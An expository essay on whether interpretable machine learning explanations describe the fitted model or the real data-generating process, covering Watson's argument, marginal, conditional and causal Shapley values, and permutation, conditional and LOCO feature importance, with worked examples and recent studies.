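# Do Interpretable Machine Learning Explanations Describe the Model or the World?

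## Watson's argument that explanations have two possible targets

Interpretable machine learning (IML), which many researchers call explainable AI, is the branch of computer science that tries to make the predictions of complex models understandable to people. Most IML methods start from a trained model. This fitted model, f, is a function that takes a set of input features (such as age, blood pressure, or the activity of a gene) and returns a prediction. An IML method then reports which features mattered to that prediction, and how much.

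An engineer may read an explanation such as "heart rate mattered" as a fact about the model f, while a doctor may read it as a fact about a disease. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argued that the field had never properly separated these two readings. He called the problem "ambiguous fidelity" because everyone agrees that explanations should be faithful, but few people say what they should be faithful to. His other two challenges are that most IML methods report no error rates, so nobody can test their output severely, and that they present an explanation as a finished product, although people come to understand things by asking further questions.

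The paper's running example is a patient named Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease. A software company licenses the model to doctors. Jack has no outward symptoms and does not fit the usual profile, and the treatment is aggressive and possibly dangerous. His general practitioner, Dr. Jill, is as puzzled as he is. When they ask the company why the model gave this diagnosis, the company replies that they should accept it because the model is very accurate.

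That reply may well be true, but it answers neither question Jack could be asking. He might want to know what in the model (its training data, its parameters) led from his medical record to this output. Or he might want to know what in his body makes the diagnosis correct, if it is correct. The second question is about the data-generating process, which is whatever in the world produces the features and the outcome. Here that is mostly Jack's physiology, but it also includes doctors' decisions about which tests to run and what to record.

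### Why the question is causal

Watson treats both versions of Jack's question as requests for causes. He borrows his standard from the philosopher James Woodward, who sets three conditions on a causal explanation of an outcome Y by some variables X:

1. The generalisations in the explanation are at least approximately accurate, and so are the observations X = x and Y = y.
2. According to the explanation, Y = y under an intervention that sets X = x.
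3. Some possible intervention would set X to a different value x′, and the explanation correctly gives the different outcome y′ that would follow.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. It is written do(X = x) to distinguish it from merely observing that X equals x. Suppose that all the men in a study take a drug and none of the women do. If the people who took the drug recover more often, the drug may have helped them, or men may recover more often anyway. In the second case, sex is a confounder because it influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, so the two would be correlated even if the drug did nothing. If a researcher instead assigns the drug by coin toss, sex no longer influences who takes it. The recovery rate among people who happen to take the drug, P(Y | X = 1), can therefore differ a good deal from the rate when a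 researcher assigns it, P(Y | do(X = 1)).

If we lower the heart rate in Jack's record, change nothing else, and find that the model f no longer predicts the disease, then heart rate was causally responsible for the original prediction. This test satisfies all three of Woodward's conditions if Y is the output of f, but it hasn't yet established anything if Y is the disease itself. Woodward's first condition requires accuracy, and Watson complains that IML researchers have left open what an explanation should be accurate about.

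One can object to saying that a model's inputs cause its outputs, since a fitted model is a mathematical function, and working out its value for a new input looks more like calculation than experiment. The argument depends little on this objection, because the relation between input and output differs from the relation between a bodily mechanism and a disease, whether or not "cause" is the right word for the former.

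### Easy on the model, hard in the world

Claims about causes in the world face some old difficulties. A regularity that has held so far may stop holding. An unmeasured confounder may produce a correlation. No one can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so any claim about an individual effect rests partly on what would have happened otherwise.

These problems do not arise when studying f, provided that f is static (it does not retrain between queries), deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and accessible (queries cost little or nothing). Dr. Jill can enter Jack's record twice, once with each heart rate, and see both results. Watson grants that the three conditions sometimes fail. Some of these problems return if the model's owner updates it every week or lets nobody outside the company query it.

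Querying the model is also "easy" only in a limited sense. We can get its output for any single input, but thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion inputs, so someone has to decide which to try and how to average the results.

Watson argues that a fact about f may not be a fact about the disease, even when f predicts perfectly, because heart rate may be a reliable proxy for some unobserved mechanism that drives the disease. In a toy version, a hidden mechanism Z is either present (1) or absent (0). When present, it causes the disease and speeds up the heart, and nothing else affects either, so the rule "fast heart, therefore disease" is never wrong. If we change the heart rate in Jack's record from fast to slow, f switches its output to healthy. But if a drug slows his actual heart, he still has the mechanism and therefore the disease. In symbols, f(slow) = 0, while P(disease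 | do(heart rate = slow)) = P(Z = 1), the share of people who have the mechanism. The accuracy figures would not reveal this difference, because they come from patients whose heart rates nobody had altered.

The two levels can also differ because features depend on one another. In a patient, a change in heart rate may come with a change in another recorded variable. The inputs to f can be changed independently, so a query that alters one and holds the rest fixed may describe a patient who could not exist. The output for that patient is still a fact about f, but it is much less clear what a doctor could learn from it.

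Watson retells a well-known medical case in which a model for sorting pneumonia patients by risk gave those with a history of asthma a low probability of death. Patients with asthma did have a low death rate in the records, because doctors knew they were in danger and sent them quickly to intensive care, where the extra attention helped them survive. The explanation "asthma reduced the predicted risk" would be faithful to both the model and the records. But a hospital that took it to mean that asthma itself lowers the risk, and stopped giving these patients priority, would put them in danger.

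Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make the same point about machine learning in science. Scientists check that a model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the model. Neither check tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon does, but a claim about the phenomenon's structure requires that it does.

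### Link uncertainty

Watson cites a related, earlier diagnosis from Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to scientists understanding a phenomenon through a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan's argument rests on comparing neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the link between the model and the disease is strong, and the model can add to what they understand. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts a wide range of diseases from medical records. It did poorly on diabetes without complications, which should have been an easy case, and its developers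 suspected this was because doctors screen for the condition so routinely. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model was partly tracking physicians' decisions to order tests. Clinical trials or long-term studies of patients might strengthen the weak link between this model and the diseases it predicts, but examining the network's weights more closely would not.

Watson observes that a person who asks "why this diagnosis?" may want to know about either the model or the world. Which one they mean is a question that comes before Sullivan's, which is how well the evidence supports inferences from the model to the world, and it arises even when that evidence is good. The two points fit together because link uncertainty matters only to someone asking about the world.

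The nature of the uncertainty is still in dispute. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that machine learning models are already empirically grounded, and that scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies a model has found. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty". On her view, Dr. Jill could be certain that heart rate is regularly associated with Jack's disease and still not know what produces the association. This seems to describe the toy case above better, since the data there fully support the rule and we are ignorant only about Z.

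### Two ways to vary a feature

Watson mainly applies his distinction to a dispute about where explanation methods should get replacement values for a feature. To find out how much heart rate mattered to Jack's diagnosis, a method has to replace his heart rate with other values and see what f returns.

Marginal sampling draws replacement heart rates from the whole dataset and ignores Jack's other features, while conditional sampling draws them from the heart rates that are plausible given those features. If Jack takes a medicine that slows the heart, marginal sampling will pair the medicine with fast heart rates that hardly any patient on it has, and conditional sampling will not. If X_j is the feature being replaced and x_−j is the values of all the others, marginal sampling draws from P(X_j) and conditional sampling draws from P(X_j | x_−j). The two distributions are the same when the features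 are independent, which they rarely are in medical data.

Critics of marginal sampling object that it judges a model by its behaviour on impossible patients. Its defenders answer that f contains no rule tying the medicine to the heart rate, so changing one input and leaving the others alone is the right way to find out what f does. Each camp says that its own method recovers causal effects and that the other's does not. Watson thinks that both are right about their own method, because the marginal camp means effects within the fitted model and the conditional camp means effects in the data-generating process. He also states this contrast formally as a pair of null hypotheses. He therefore considers the debate "dissolved (rather than resolved)", since the two camps were asking different questions and had no reason to expect the same answer. He objects to papers that present conditional measures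 as an improvement on marginal ones, and compares the two to perpendicular lines that meet at a point rather than to stages on a single line from crude to refined.

Watson uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's account of information to explain how two correct answers can seem to contradict each other. Floridi holds that any piece of information consists of a question and a yes-or-no answer, and that the question has truth conditions only once someone has fixed its context, level of abstraction and purpose. His example is "Is there beer in the fridge?" Someone preparing for a party wants to know whether there is beer for tonight. Another person may want to know whether the household usually keeps beer there, and a third, carrying groceries, may only want to know whether there is room. If the fridge usually holds beer but is empty now, the correct answer is no for the first person and yes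 for the second.

The level of Jack's question also depends on its purpose. If he suspects that the model misdiagnosed him because of his race, he is auditing the model and needs to learn how f uses race, however badly that matches medical reality. If instead Dr. Jill trusts the model and thinks it may have picked up an unknown marker of the disease, she is asking about the body and using f to study it.

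Watson therefore recommends marginal measures for auditing a model or finding its faults, and conditional measures for discovery and planning, where the model helps people learn about a system that is too complex, costly or risky to probe directly. For discovery, he says that analysts must do more than change the sampling scheme. They must also work carefully to understand how the features vary together, and build a structural causal model, an explicit account of which variables act on which.

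Watson's argument about auditing looks secure. If the question is what f does with an input, then varying that input alone answers it, and the unrealistic patients this creates are acceptable. His argument about the world needs more support than Floridi's theory can give. The theory shows that a question about the world differs from a question about the model, but not that conditional sampling answers the question about the world. In the toy case, a conditional measure would give heart rate credit for predicting a disease that it does not cause. Watson (2021) in effect concedes this in *Rational Shapley Values* by moving discovery and planning to a third kind of sampling that draws on causal knowledge.

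### An earlier version of the distinction

*Rational Shapley Values* came out before the *Synthese* paper, although it contains the later view. Watson submitted the *Synthese* paper in August 2020, and the journal accepted it in November 2021 and published it in March 2022. An earlier version was a chapter of his Oxford thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), which Floridi co-supervised.

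Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction before Watson. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, published in June 2020, two months before Watson submitted his paper, they used a loan model and a simulated cancer-drug problem to argue that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the application. (They call marginal sampling "interventional", because it intervenes on the inputs of f, and conditional sampling "observational".) Watson does not cite them in the *Synthese* paper, in the thesis or in *Rational Shapley Values*, though the *Synthese* paper cites other work by three of the four researchers. With only two months between the papers, he may well have reached the idea independently. Chen and colleagues still gave the practical advice first, and Watson adds the philosophical argument for it.

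Chen and colleagues also differ from Watson in holding that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications, whereas he declines to rank the targets. They are less consistent than Watson about what the alternative to the model is. They first describe it as the correlations in the data and later, when discussing cancer biology, as a natural mechanism in the world. These can differ greatly. In the pneumonia records, asthma really was correlated with survival, but intensive care produced the correlation.

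## How Shapley values change with the treatment of missing features

Much of the argument over marginal and conditional sampling concerns Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the input features. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for cooperative games, in which several players earn a payout together and need a fair way to split it. In machine learning, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction.

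The calculation reveals the features of a case one at a time. Before it reveals anything about Jack, his expected prediction is simply the average over all patients. Revealing his heart rate moves that expectation, revealing his age moves it again, and after the last feature it equals f(x). A feature's contribution is the size of the move it produces. This depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages the contribution over all possible orders. For n features, the value for feature i is

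φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here v(S) is the expected prediction when we know only the features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. The values always add up to f(x) minus the average prediction.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole payout, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never changes v gets nothing, and a player's share in two combined games is the sum of the shares in each. The proof accounts for much of the method's appeal. But it takes v as given, and a trained model does not come with a v. A model that expects thirty inputs cannot run on three, so somebody has to decide what to put in place of the other twenty-seven. If R stands for the missing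 features, the two usual choices are:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

These apply marginal and conditional sampling to all the missing features at once.

### A model that ignores one of its features

Let f(x) = x1, so the model returns its first input and ignores its second. Both features are standard normal, their correlation is 0.8, and we want to explain the prediction at (1, 1). The average prediction is 0 and the prediction at this point is 1, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to 1.

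Under both versions, v = 0 when we know neither feature, and v = 1 when we know X1, whether or not we also know X2. The versions differ only in v({2}), the expected output when we know that X2 = 1 but have to guess X1. Marginal sampling gives 0 because it ignores the correlation between X1 and X2, while conditional sampling uses it and gives 0.8.

If X1 comes first, both versions give it a credit of 1 and give X2 0. If X2 comes first, the marginal version still gives 1 to X1 and 0 to X2, but the conditional version gives 0.2 to X1 and 0.8 to X2. Averaging the two orders produces marginal values of 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, and conditional values of 0.6 for X1 and 0.4 for X2, even though the model doesn't use X2.

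If the features have correlation ρ, the conditional Shapley values at this point are 1 − ρ/2 for the used feature and ρ/2 for the unused one, so an unused feature that perfectly duplicates a used one gets half the credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, based their argument against conditional sampling on a binary version of this example.

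The 0.4 is defensible as a statement about information, since knowing X2 helps predict the model's output, but it is wrong as a description of what f does with X2.

### Adding causal direction

A correlation of 0.8 could arise because X2 causes X1, because X1 causes X2, or because something else causes both. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed a version of v(S) that depends on which of these is true. They replace conditioning with intervention in the world:

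v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

If X2 causes X1, setting X2 to 1 raises the average of X1 to 0.8, so the Shapley values match the conditional ones. If X1 causes X2, setting X2 does not change X1, so the Shapley values match the marginal ones.

| Version of v(S) | v({2}) | Value for X1 | Value for X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, if X2 causes X1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
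| Causal, if X1 causes X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if a hidden factor causes both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Conditional values do not show causal direction, because they depend only on the model and the joint distribution of the features, which are the same in all three causal stories. Heskes and colleagues also proved that causal values equal marginal values if every dependence among the features comes from hidden common causes, and equal conditional values if every dependence comes from features influencing one another in both directions.

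Heskes and colleagues' main example is bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal values, which treated season as a possible cause of the weather, gave credit to both season and temperature, and they differed between the two days because 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. The user has to supply the causal ordering, however, because the same data are compatible with several. Heskes and colleagues prefer causal values because they resemble the way people assign causes, but they left it to later user studies to test whether practitioners find them helpful.

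Marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values all explain f(X), and none of them involves the real outcome Y. In the toy case of the hidden mechanism, heart rate is the model's only feature, so it gets all the credit under all three versions, although it does not cause the disease. A causal Shapley value describes how the *prediction* would move if somebody changed a feature in the world. Even Heskes and colleagues blur this distinction when they write in their discussion that each contribution estimates a feature's total effect "on the target".

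### Two meanings of "interventional"

Researchers often call marginal Shapley values "interventional", which makes them sound like the causal values above. The name comes from an argument by Janzing and colleagues, who distinguish an object's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an intervention can change one input without changing the object or the other inputs. The missing inputs therefore keep their ordinary distribution, so the expected output under the intervention equals the marginal average.

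In this usual sense, "interventional" means intervening on the model's inputs, and Janzing and colleagues state explicitly that they make no claim about causes outside the computer. Heskes and colleagues also write the expected output given do(X_S = x_S), but mean something different by it. They called their own values "causal" because "interventional" already had this narrower meaning.

### Unused features against impossible inputs

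The dispute grew out of a mismatch between theory and implementation in SHAP, the most widely used software for computing Shapley values of predictions, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Their theory used the conditional v(S), but conditional averages are hard to estimate, so the program used marginal ones instead, on the simplifying assumption that the features were independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) then developed better estimates of the conditional version. According to Heskes and colleagues, they argued that marginal values may give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal version had been right from the start and that the theory was mistaken.

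Their main complaint is that conditional values credit features the model never uses. This doesn't break Shapley's condition that a player who never changes v gets nothing, because that condition is about v, not f. In the worked example, learning X2 changes the conditional v from 0 to 0.8. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, raised the same complaint and proposed a stricter axiom, Dummy, that applies to the model itself. It requires that a feature get zero if changing it never changes the output of f, whatever the other inputs are. They also pointed out that Shapley's uniqueness proof means little when the game can be defined in so many ways that give very different results.

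Chen and colleagues report that Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) took the other side, objecting that marginal sampling uses impossible inputs. In the worked example, it runs f at points such as (−2, 1). Among cases with X2 = 1, X1 has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −2 is more than four and a half standard deviations from the mean. This is harmless for f(x) = x1, since we know the formula. But a flexible model fitted to data has learned nothing about that region, and its output there may be close to arbitrary.

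Suppose X1 and X2 are perfect copies, and let f(x) = x1 and g(x) = x2. The two models agree on every case that can occur. But at (1, 1), the marginal Shapley values for X1 and X2 are (1, 0) under f and (0, 1) under g, while the conditional values are (1/2, 1/2) under both. An auditor may need to know which feature a model uses, perhaps because the features come from two sensors and one is about to fail. A scientist studying the cases themselves would learn nothing from the difference in marginal values.

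Impossible inputs can also mislead auditors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained a model to discriminate on realistic cases while standard SHAP explanations hid the discrimination. The attack works because the explanation program sends the model many unrealistic queries, on which the model can behave differently. Marginal values are still facts about f here, but they are averages that include behaviour no applicant will encounter.

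Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argued for marginal values. He shows that with two features, conditional values are the average of the values under two opposite causal assumptions, provided that each assumption counts only the order in which the cause comes first. In the worked example, X1 and X2 get 1 and 0 if X1 causes X2, and 0.2 and 0.8 if X2 causes X1, which average to 0.6 and 0.4. He concludes that conditional sampling treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally unsound. The arithmetic is correct, but it follows directly from the definition of a Shapley value, which averages over those two orders. It is an objection to reading conditional values as causal effects, but not to reading them only as statements about information, which assumes no causal link in either direction.

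Other critics see a more fundamental problem than the choice of sampling. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the game-theoretic set-up does not match the uses people propose for it, and advised against Shapley explanations outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. They objected to both marginal and conditional values, and saw the use of causal knowledge as a further complication. Merrick and Taly (2019) reached a milder conclusion in *The Explanation Game*. They argued that axioms alone do not make an explanation relevant, so analysts should first state a contrast, such as why this loan application scored lower than the ones the bank accepted, and then build the game around it. This is close to Watson's view that the two camps were answering different questions.

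### What Chen and colleagues tested

Chen and colleagues' 2020 experiments remain a standard reference for matching the method to the purpose. To show that an unused feature can receive credit in real data, they fitted a linear model to health survey records on 25,535 people, predicting death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so its marginal value was zero, but it received conditional credit because it correlates with the other features. Adding it to the features being explained also reduced the credit the others received. Conditional values thus depend partly on which features the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues thought this credit for unused features could help detect bias, since a model can rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers removed, but they conceded that a simple correlation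 analysis can also find stand-ins.

Their loan experiment used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, reset up to ten of them to the dataset average in each order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

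The marginal ranking puts the largest reductions first by construction. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of feature i is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is the feature's coefficient and μ_i its mean. Resetting the feature to its mean changes the score by exactly this amount. Chen and colleagues give this algebra when they explain the result. The test confirms that marginal values describe the model's score, but it is not independent evidence that they help applicants, who cannot reset their age and whose other circumstances may shift when they change one. Janzing and colleagues' simulations have the same weakness, because they measured error in linear models against β_i(x_i − μ_i) as the correct answer.

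The third experiment tested how well each method identified the genes that determine a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then counted how many of the 40 each method ranked near the top. Their model was a Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the true genes than marginal values did, because they gave some credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped but that were correlated with genes it kept.

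Switching from the Lasso to the Elastic Net, a related regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes, worked about as well. When Chen and colleagues made this change, marginal values also recovered more of the true genes, which suggests that part of the problem was the Lasso's tendency to pick one gene and discard those correlated with it. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. The simulation was also a favourable setting for causal discovery, since the chosen genes produced the response directly and no hidden factor influenced both genes and response. It shows that spreading credit can help when the causes are among the measured features, but neither method could find the cause in the heart-rate case, where it is missing from the data.

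### An audit and a checklist in 2026

None of these experiments involved people reading the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) reports a study in which 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on credit, income, maternal health and payment fraud. Participants saw the model's risk score and, except in control cases, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They judged whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The researchers varied which of eight Shapley versions produced the chart and kept the rest of the screen the same.

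No version reliably improved accuracy, but conditional values did raise confidence. With them, the odds of reporting a higher confidence level were 1.58 times those without an explanation. The ratio for marginal values was 1.11, which is within the margin of error of no effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without deciding any better. They write in their abstract that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, which is too strong given the result for marginal values and a ratio of 1.02 for another version. Realistic inputs evidently do not make an explanation easier to read, since participants gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that draws every missing feature separately and so creates even more impossible combinations than ordinary marginal sampling.

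The comparison has limits. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each version of Shapley values. The top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation only 63% of the time for conditional values, compared with 80% for marginal values. The accuracy estimates are also too uncertain to rule out moderate gains or losses. The researchers left out causal Shapley values because they considered them too slow and too dependent on causal assumptions for live fraud checks, so the user test that Heskes and colleagues called for is still missing. Participants judged cases, and the researchers did not test whether they understood the model or the process behind the data.

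In July 2026, after surveying 105 works, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting such explanations, covering the question, the method and the evidence. Researchers would state which model output they are explaining, which reference data they used, which v(S) they chose, how large the approximation error is, and which known failures might apply. Sarpong and Commey argue that "the Shapley value" of a feature is underdetermined if it is reported without these choices. One of their sample reports, for a credit model, specifies marginal sampling and includes a warning that income has a correlation of 0.71 with the debt-to-income ratio. They have not tested whether the checklist changes how readers interpret results.

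Most of the items would help a reader reproduce a number. Only the last one, on known failures, is relevant to whether an author may apply the number to the world, because Sarpong and Commey include among those failures reading an attribution as a causal effect. In the undated preprint *We need to explain our explanations*, Pliatsika proposes a similar disclosure card that begins with the explanation's intended context. An author could use that entry to say whether the explanation is for checking Jack's model or for learning about his disease, which a reader cannot work out from v(S) alone.

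## What feature importance scores measure

Feature importance scores measure how much worse a model predicts, over a whole dataset, when it loses access to a feature. Unlike Shapley values, they compare predictions with the real outcome Y, so people easily read them as facts about the world. How accurate that reading is depends on how the method removes the feature.

### Three ways to take a feature away

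Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. To score heart rate, an analyst shuffles the heart-rate column so that patients get one another's values, runs the same model on the altered records, and measures how much the average error rises. This is marginal sampling applied to one feature, whereas conditional importance uses conditional sampling. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance trains a new model without the column.

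Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write the scores as follows, where L is the loss (the penalty for an error, such as its square):

- Permutation: E[ L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_−j)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ], with X̃_j drawn from P(X_j)
- Conditional: the same expression, with X̃_j drawn from P(X_j | X_−j)
- LOCO: E[ L(Y, f_−j(X_−j)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ], where f_−j is the model trained without X_j

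Suppose again that two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.8 and the model is f(x) = x1, and that Y = X1 exactly, so f is never wrong. If we shuffle X1, the mean squared error rises to 2, because the original and shuffled values are independent. If we redraw X1 given X2, the original and redrawn values both centre on 0.8·X2 with a variance of 0.36, so the error is 0.72. If we delete X1, the best remaining prediction is 0.8·X2, with an error of 0.36. Shuffling, redrawing or deleting X2 adds no error, so X2 scores zero on all three measures.

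Conditional Shapley values gave X2 a credit of 0.4, but conditional importance measures only what X2 adds once X1 is known. It is computed by running f, so it never gives credit to a feature that f ignores.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of these results for squared error and a model that predicts perfectly. In that case, the permutation score is twice an index that equals zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. The conditional score is twice the share of Y's variance that remains when we know every other feature, which is why a share of 0.36 gave a score of 0.72.

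### Pregnant men

Shuffling a feature's column removes its relationship with the other features as well as with the outcome. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the importance score for pregnancy depends heavily on how the model extrapolates.

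They tested the effect by simulating an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features. Five of the features had the same weight, and two of those five were correlated at 0.9. They trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 cases at a time. Shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger weight. Linear models kept the right order because a straight line fitted to a linear process is still correct where there are no data. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

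A simulation by Hooker and Mentch shows how shuffling can make an irrelevant feature look important. They made Y depend on X1 alone, correlated X2 with X1, and trained a forest on 200 cases. Where there were data, the forest's predictions varied only with X1. But shuffling moves many cases into the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. There, each tree predicted the average of one of two distant groups of cases, so the forest's predictions also varied with X2.

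Borgonovo and colleagues make the same objection, giving retired children as an example of the impossible cases shuffling can create, and call shuffling "flawed". Both papers judge a score by whether it recovers the importance of features in the process that generated the data, and shuffling fails that test. But the forest's predictions do depend on X2 in the corners, so the score still describes f.

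### Features that cancel out

A permutation score can mislead about the world even when the model predicts as well as possible. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, X1 and Y are independent standard normal variables, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model is f(x) = x1 − x2. On real cases the two terms cancel, so f always predicts 0. This is the best possible prediction because both features are independent of Y, and its expected squared error is 1, the variance of Y.

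Shuffling X1 breaks the cancellation. The prediction becomes the difference between two independent draws, with a variance of 2, so the expected error rises to 1 + 2 = 3. X1 therefore has a permutation importance of 2, although it carries no information about the outcome. Its conditional importance is zero, because the only plausible value of X1 given X2 is the one it already has. Its LOCO score is also zero, because a model trained on X2 alone would still do best by predicting 0.

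Ordinary training can produce such a model. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with five features. X2 was a nearly exact copy of X1, and neither had any connection to Y. X4 was a noisier copy of X3, and the outcome was Y = X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise. They fitted a linear model with pairwise interactions, which explained 99.66% of the variance in test data but had also learned the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. When two columns are almost identical, the data determine the sum of their coefficients but barely constrain each one. The two parts of the term nearly cancel on ordinary cases, so a test on those cases cannot reveal it. Permutation importance marked both X1 and X2 as relevant.

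Ewald and colleagues state that only X5 is associated with Y given all the other features, and that conditional importance and LOCO correctly identified it. But their equations imply that X4 is also conditionally associated with Y, because X4 appears in the formula for Y and is not fully determined by X3. If the noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.1, as the linear model's test error implies, an ideal LOCO score would be about 0.02 for X4 and 2 for X5, so X4 would look like zero on a chart scaled to the largest bar. Yet removing X4 would triple the smallest achievable error, from 0.01 to 0.03.

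### What a score can establish

Ewald and colleagues worked out which claims about the data follow from a zero or nonzero score. For the three scores here, their results are:

| Score | Claim it supports | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, nonzero | X_j is associated with Y | X_j is independent of the other features given Y |
| Permutation, zero | X_j is independent of Y | The model is optimal for cross-entropy, and X_j is independent of the other features, both overall and given Y |
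| Conditional, nonzero | X_j is associated with Y given the other features | Nothing about the model |
| Conditional, zero | X_j is independent of Y given the other features | The model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| LOCO, nonzero | X_j is associated with Y given the other features | Both models are optimal, for squared error or cross-entropy |
| LOCO, zero | X_j is independent of Y given the other features | Both models are optimal for cross-entropy |

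A nonzero conditional score shows that a feature is associated with the outcome given the other features, even if the model is bad. If heart rate adds no information about a disease beyond what the other features provide, then replacing it with a fresh draw from its distribution given those features leaves the joint distribution of inputs and outcome unchanged, so no model's expected error can change.

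Even when features are independent, a feature's permutation score may not measure how well that feature alone predicts the outcome. Suppose that X1 and X2 are independent fair coin tosses and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the exclusive-or rule, XOR). Shuffling X1 lowers a perfect model's accuracy to about 50%, but knowing X1 alone does not help predict Y.

Whether a feature's importance score is zero can depend on the loss function. If X2 determines the average of Y and X1 affects only its spread, the best model for squared error ignores X1, and all three scores for X1 are zero. Cross-entropy depends on the whole predicted distribution, so an optimal model has to use X1 as well.

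LOCO compares two fitted models, and its conditions can fail in a way that is hard to notice. In an example from *xplainfi*, a software package for these scores (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), Y = 2·X1 + X3 plus noise, X2 is correlated with X1, and X4 is pure noise. Shuffling gave X2 a score of 0.152. A test based on conditional importance found no significant evidence for X2 (p = 0.11) or X4. In the LOCO test, both were significant, with a p-value of about 10⁻³³ for X4. A likely cause is that the forest program considers two features at each split when there are four, but only one when there are three. Deleting any column would then weaken the learning algorithm, and the test result would be correct that the new forest is worse.

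Burk and colleagues distinguish three targets that feature importance scores can describe: one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the data-generating process. They use "data-generating process" to mean the best possible prediction function, such as the average of Y given X. This function still describes a statistical association, and they warn that importance does not imply a causal effect.

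### Watson's two null hypotheses

Watson expressed the difference between marginal and conditional measures as a difference between two null hypotheses, the statements that a test tries to refute. With ⊥ for "is independent of", they are:

- Marginal: X_j ⊥ {Y, X_−j}
- Conditional: X_j ⊥ Y | X_−j

The marginal null requires a feature to be unrelated to the outcome and to all the other features jointly. As Watson notes, it entails the conditional null, so it is stronger and easier to refute. Watson nevertheless calls the conditional null "more restrictive". If Y = X1 and X2 is correlated with X1, X2 violates the marginal null but satisfies the conditional null, because it adds no information about Y once X1 is known.

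If the marginal null is true, shuffling X_j doesn't change the joint distribution, so the permutation score is zero for every model. A nonzero score therefore refutes the null. But the null may be false for reasons unrelated to Y. In the cancelling example, X1 violates it only because X1 equals X2.

Neither null hypothesis involves the model f, which is a more serious problem for distinguishing models from the world. Testing either one gives the same result for every model trained on the same data. When X1 and X2 are perfect copies, neither test can distinguish f(x) = x1, which ignores X2, from g(x) = x2.

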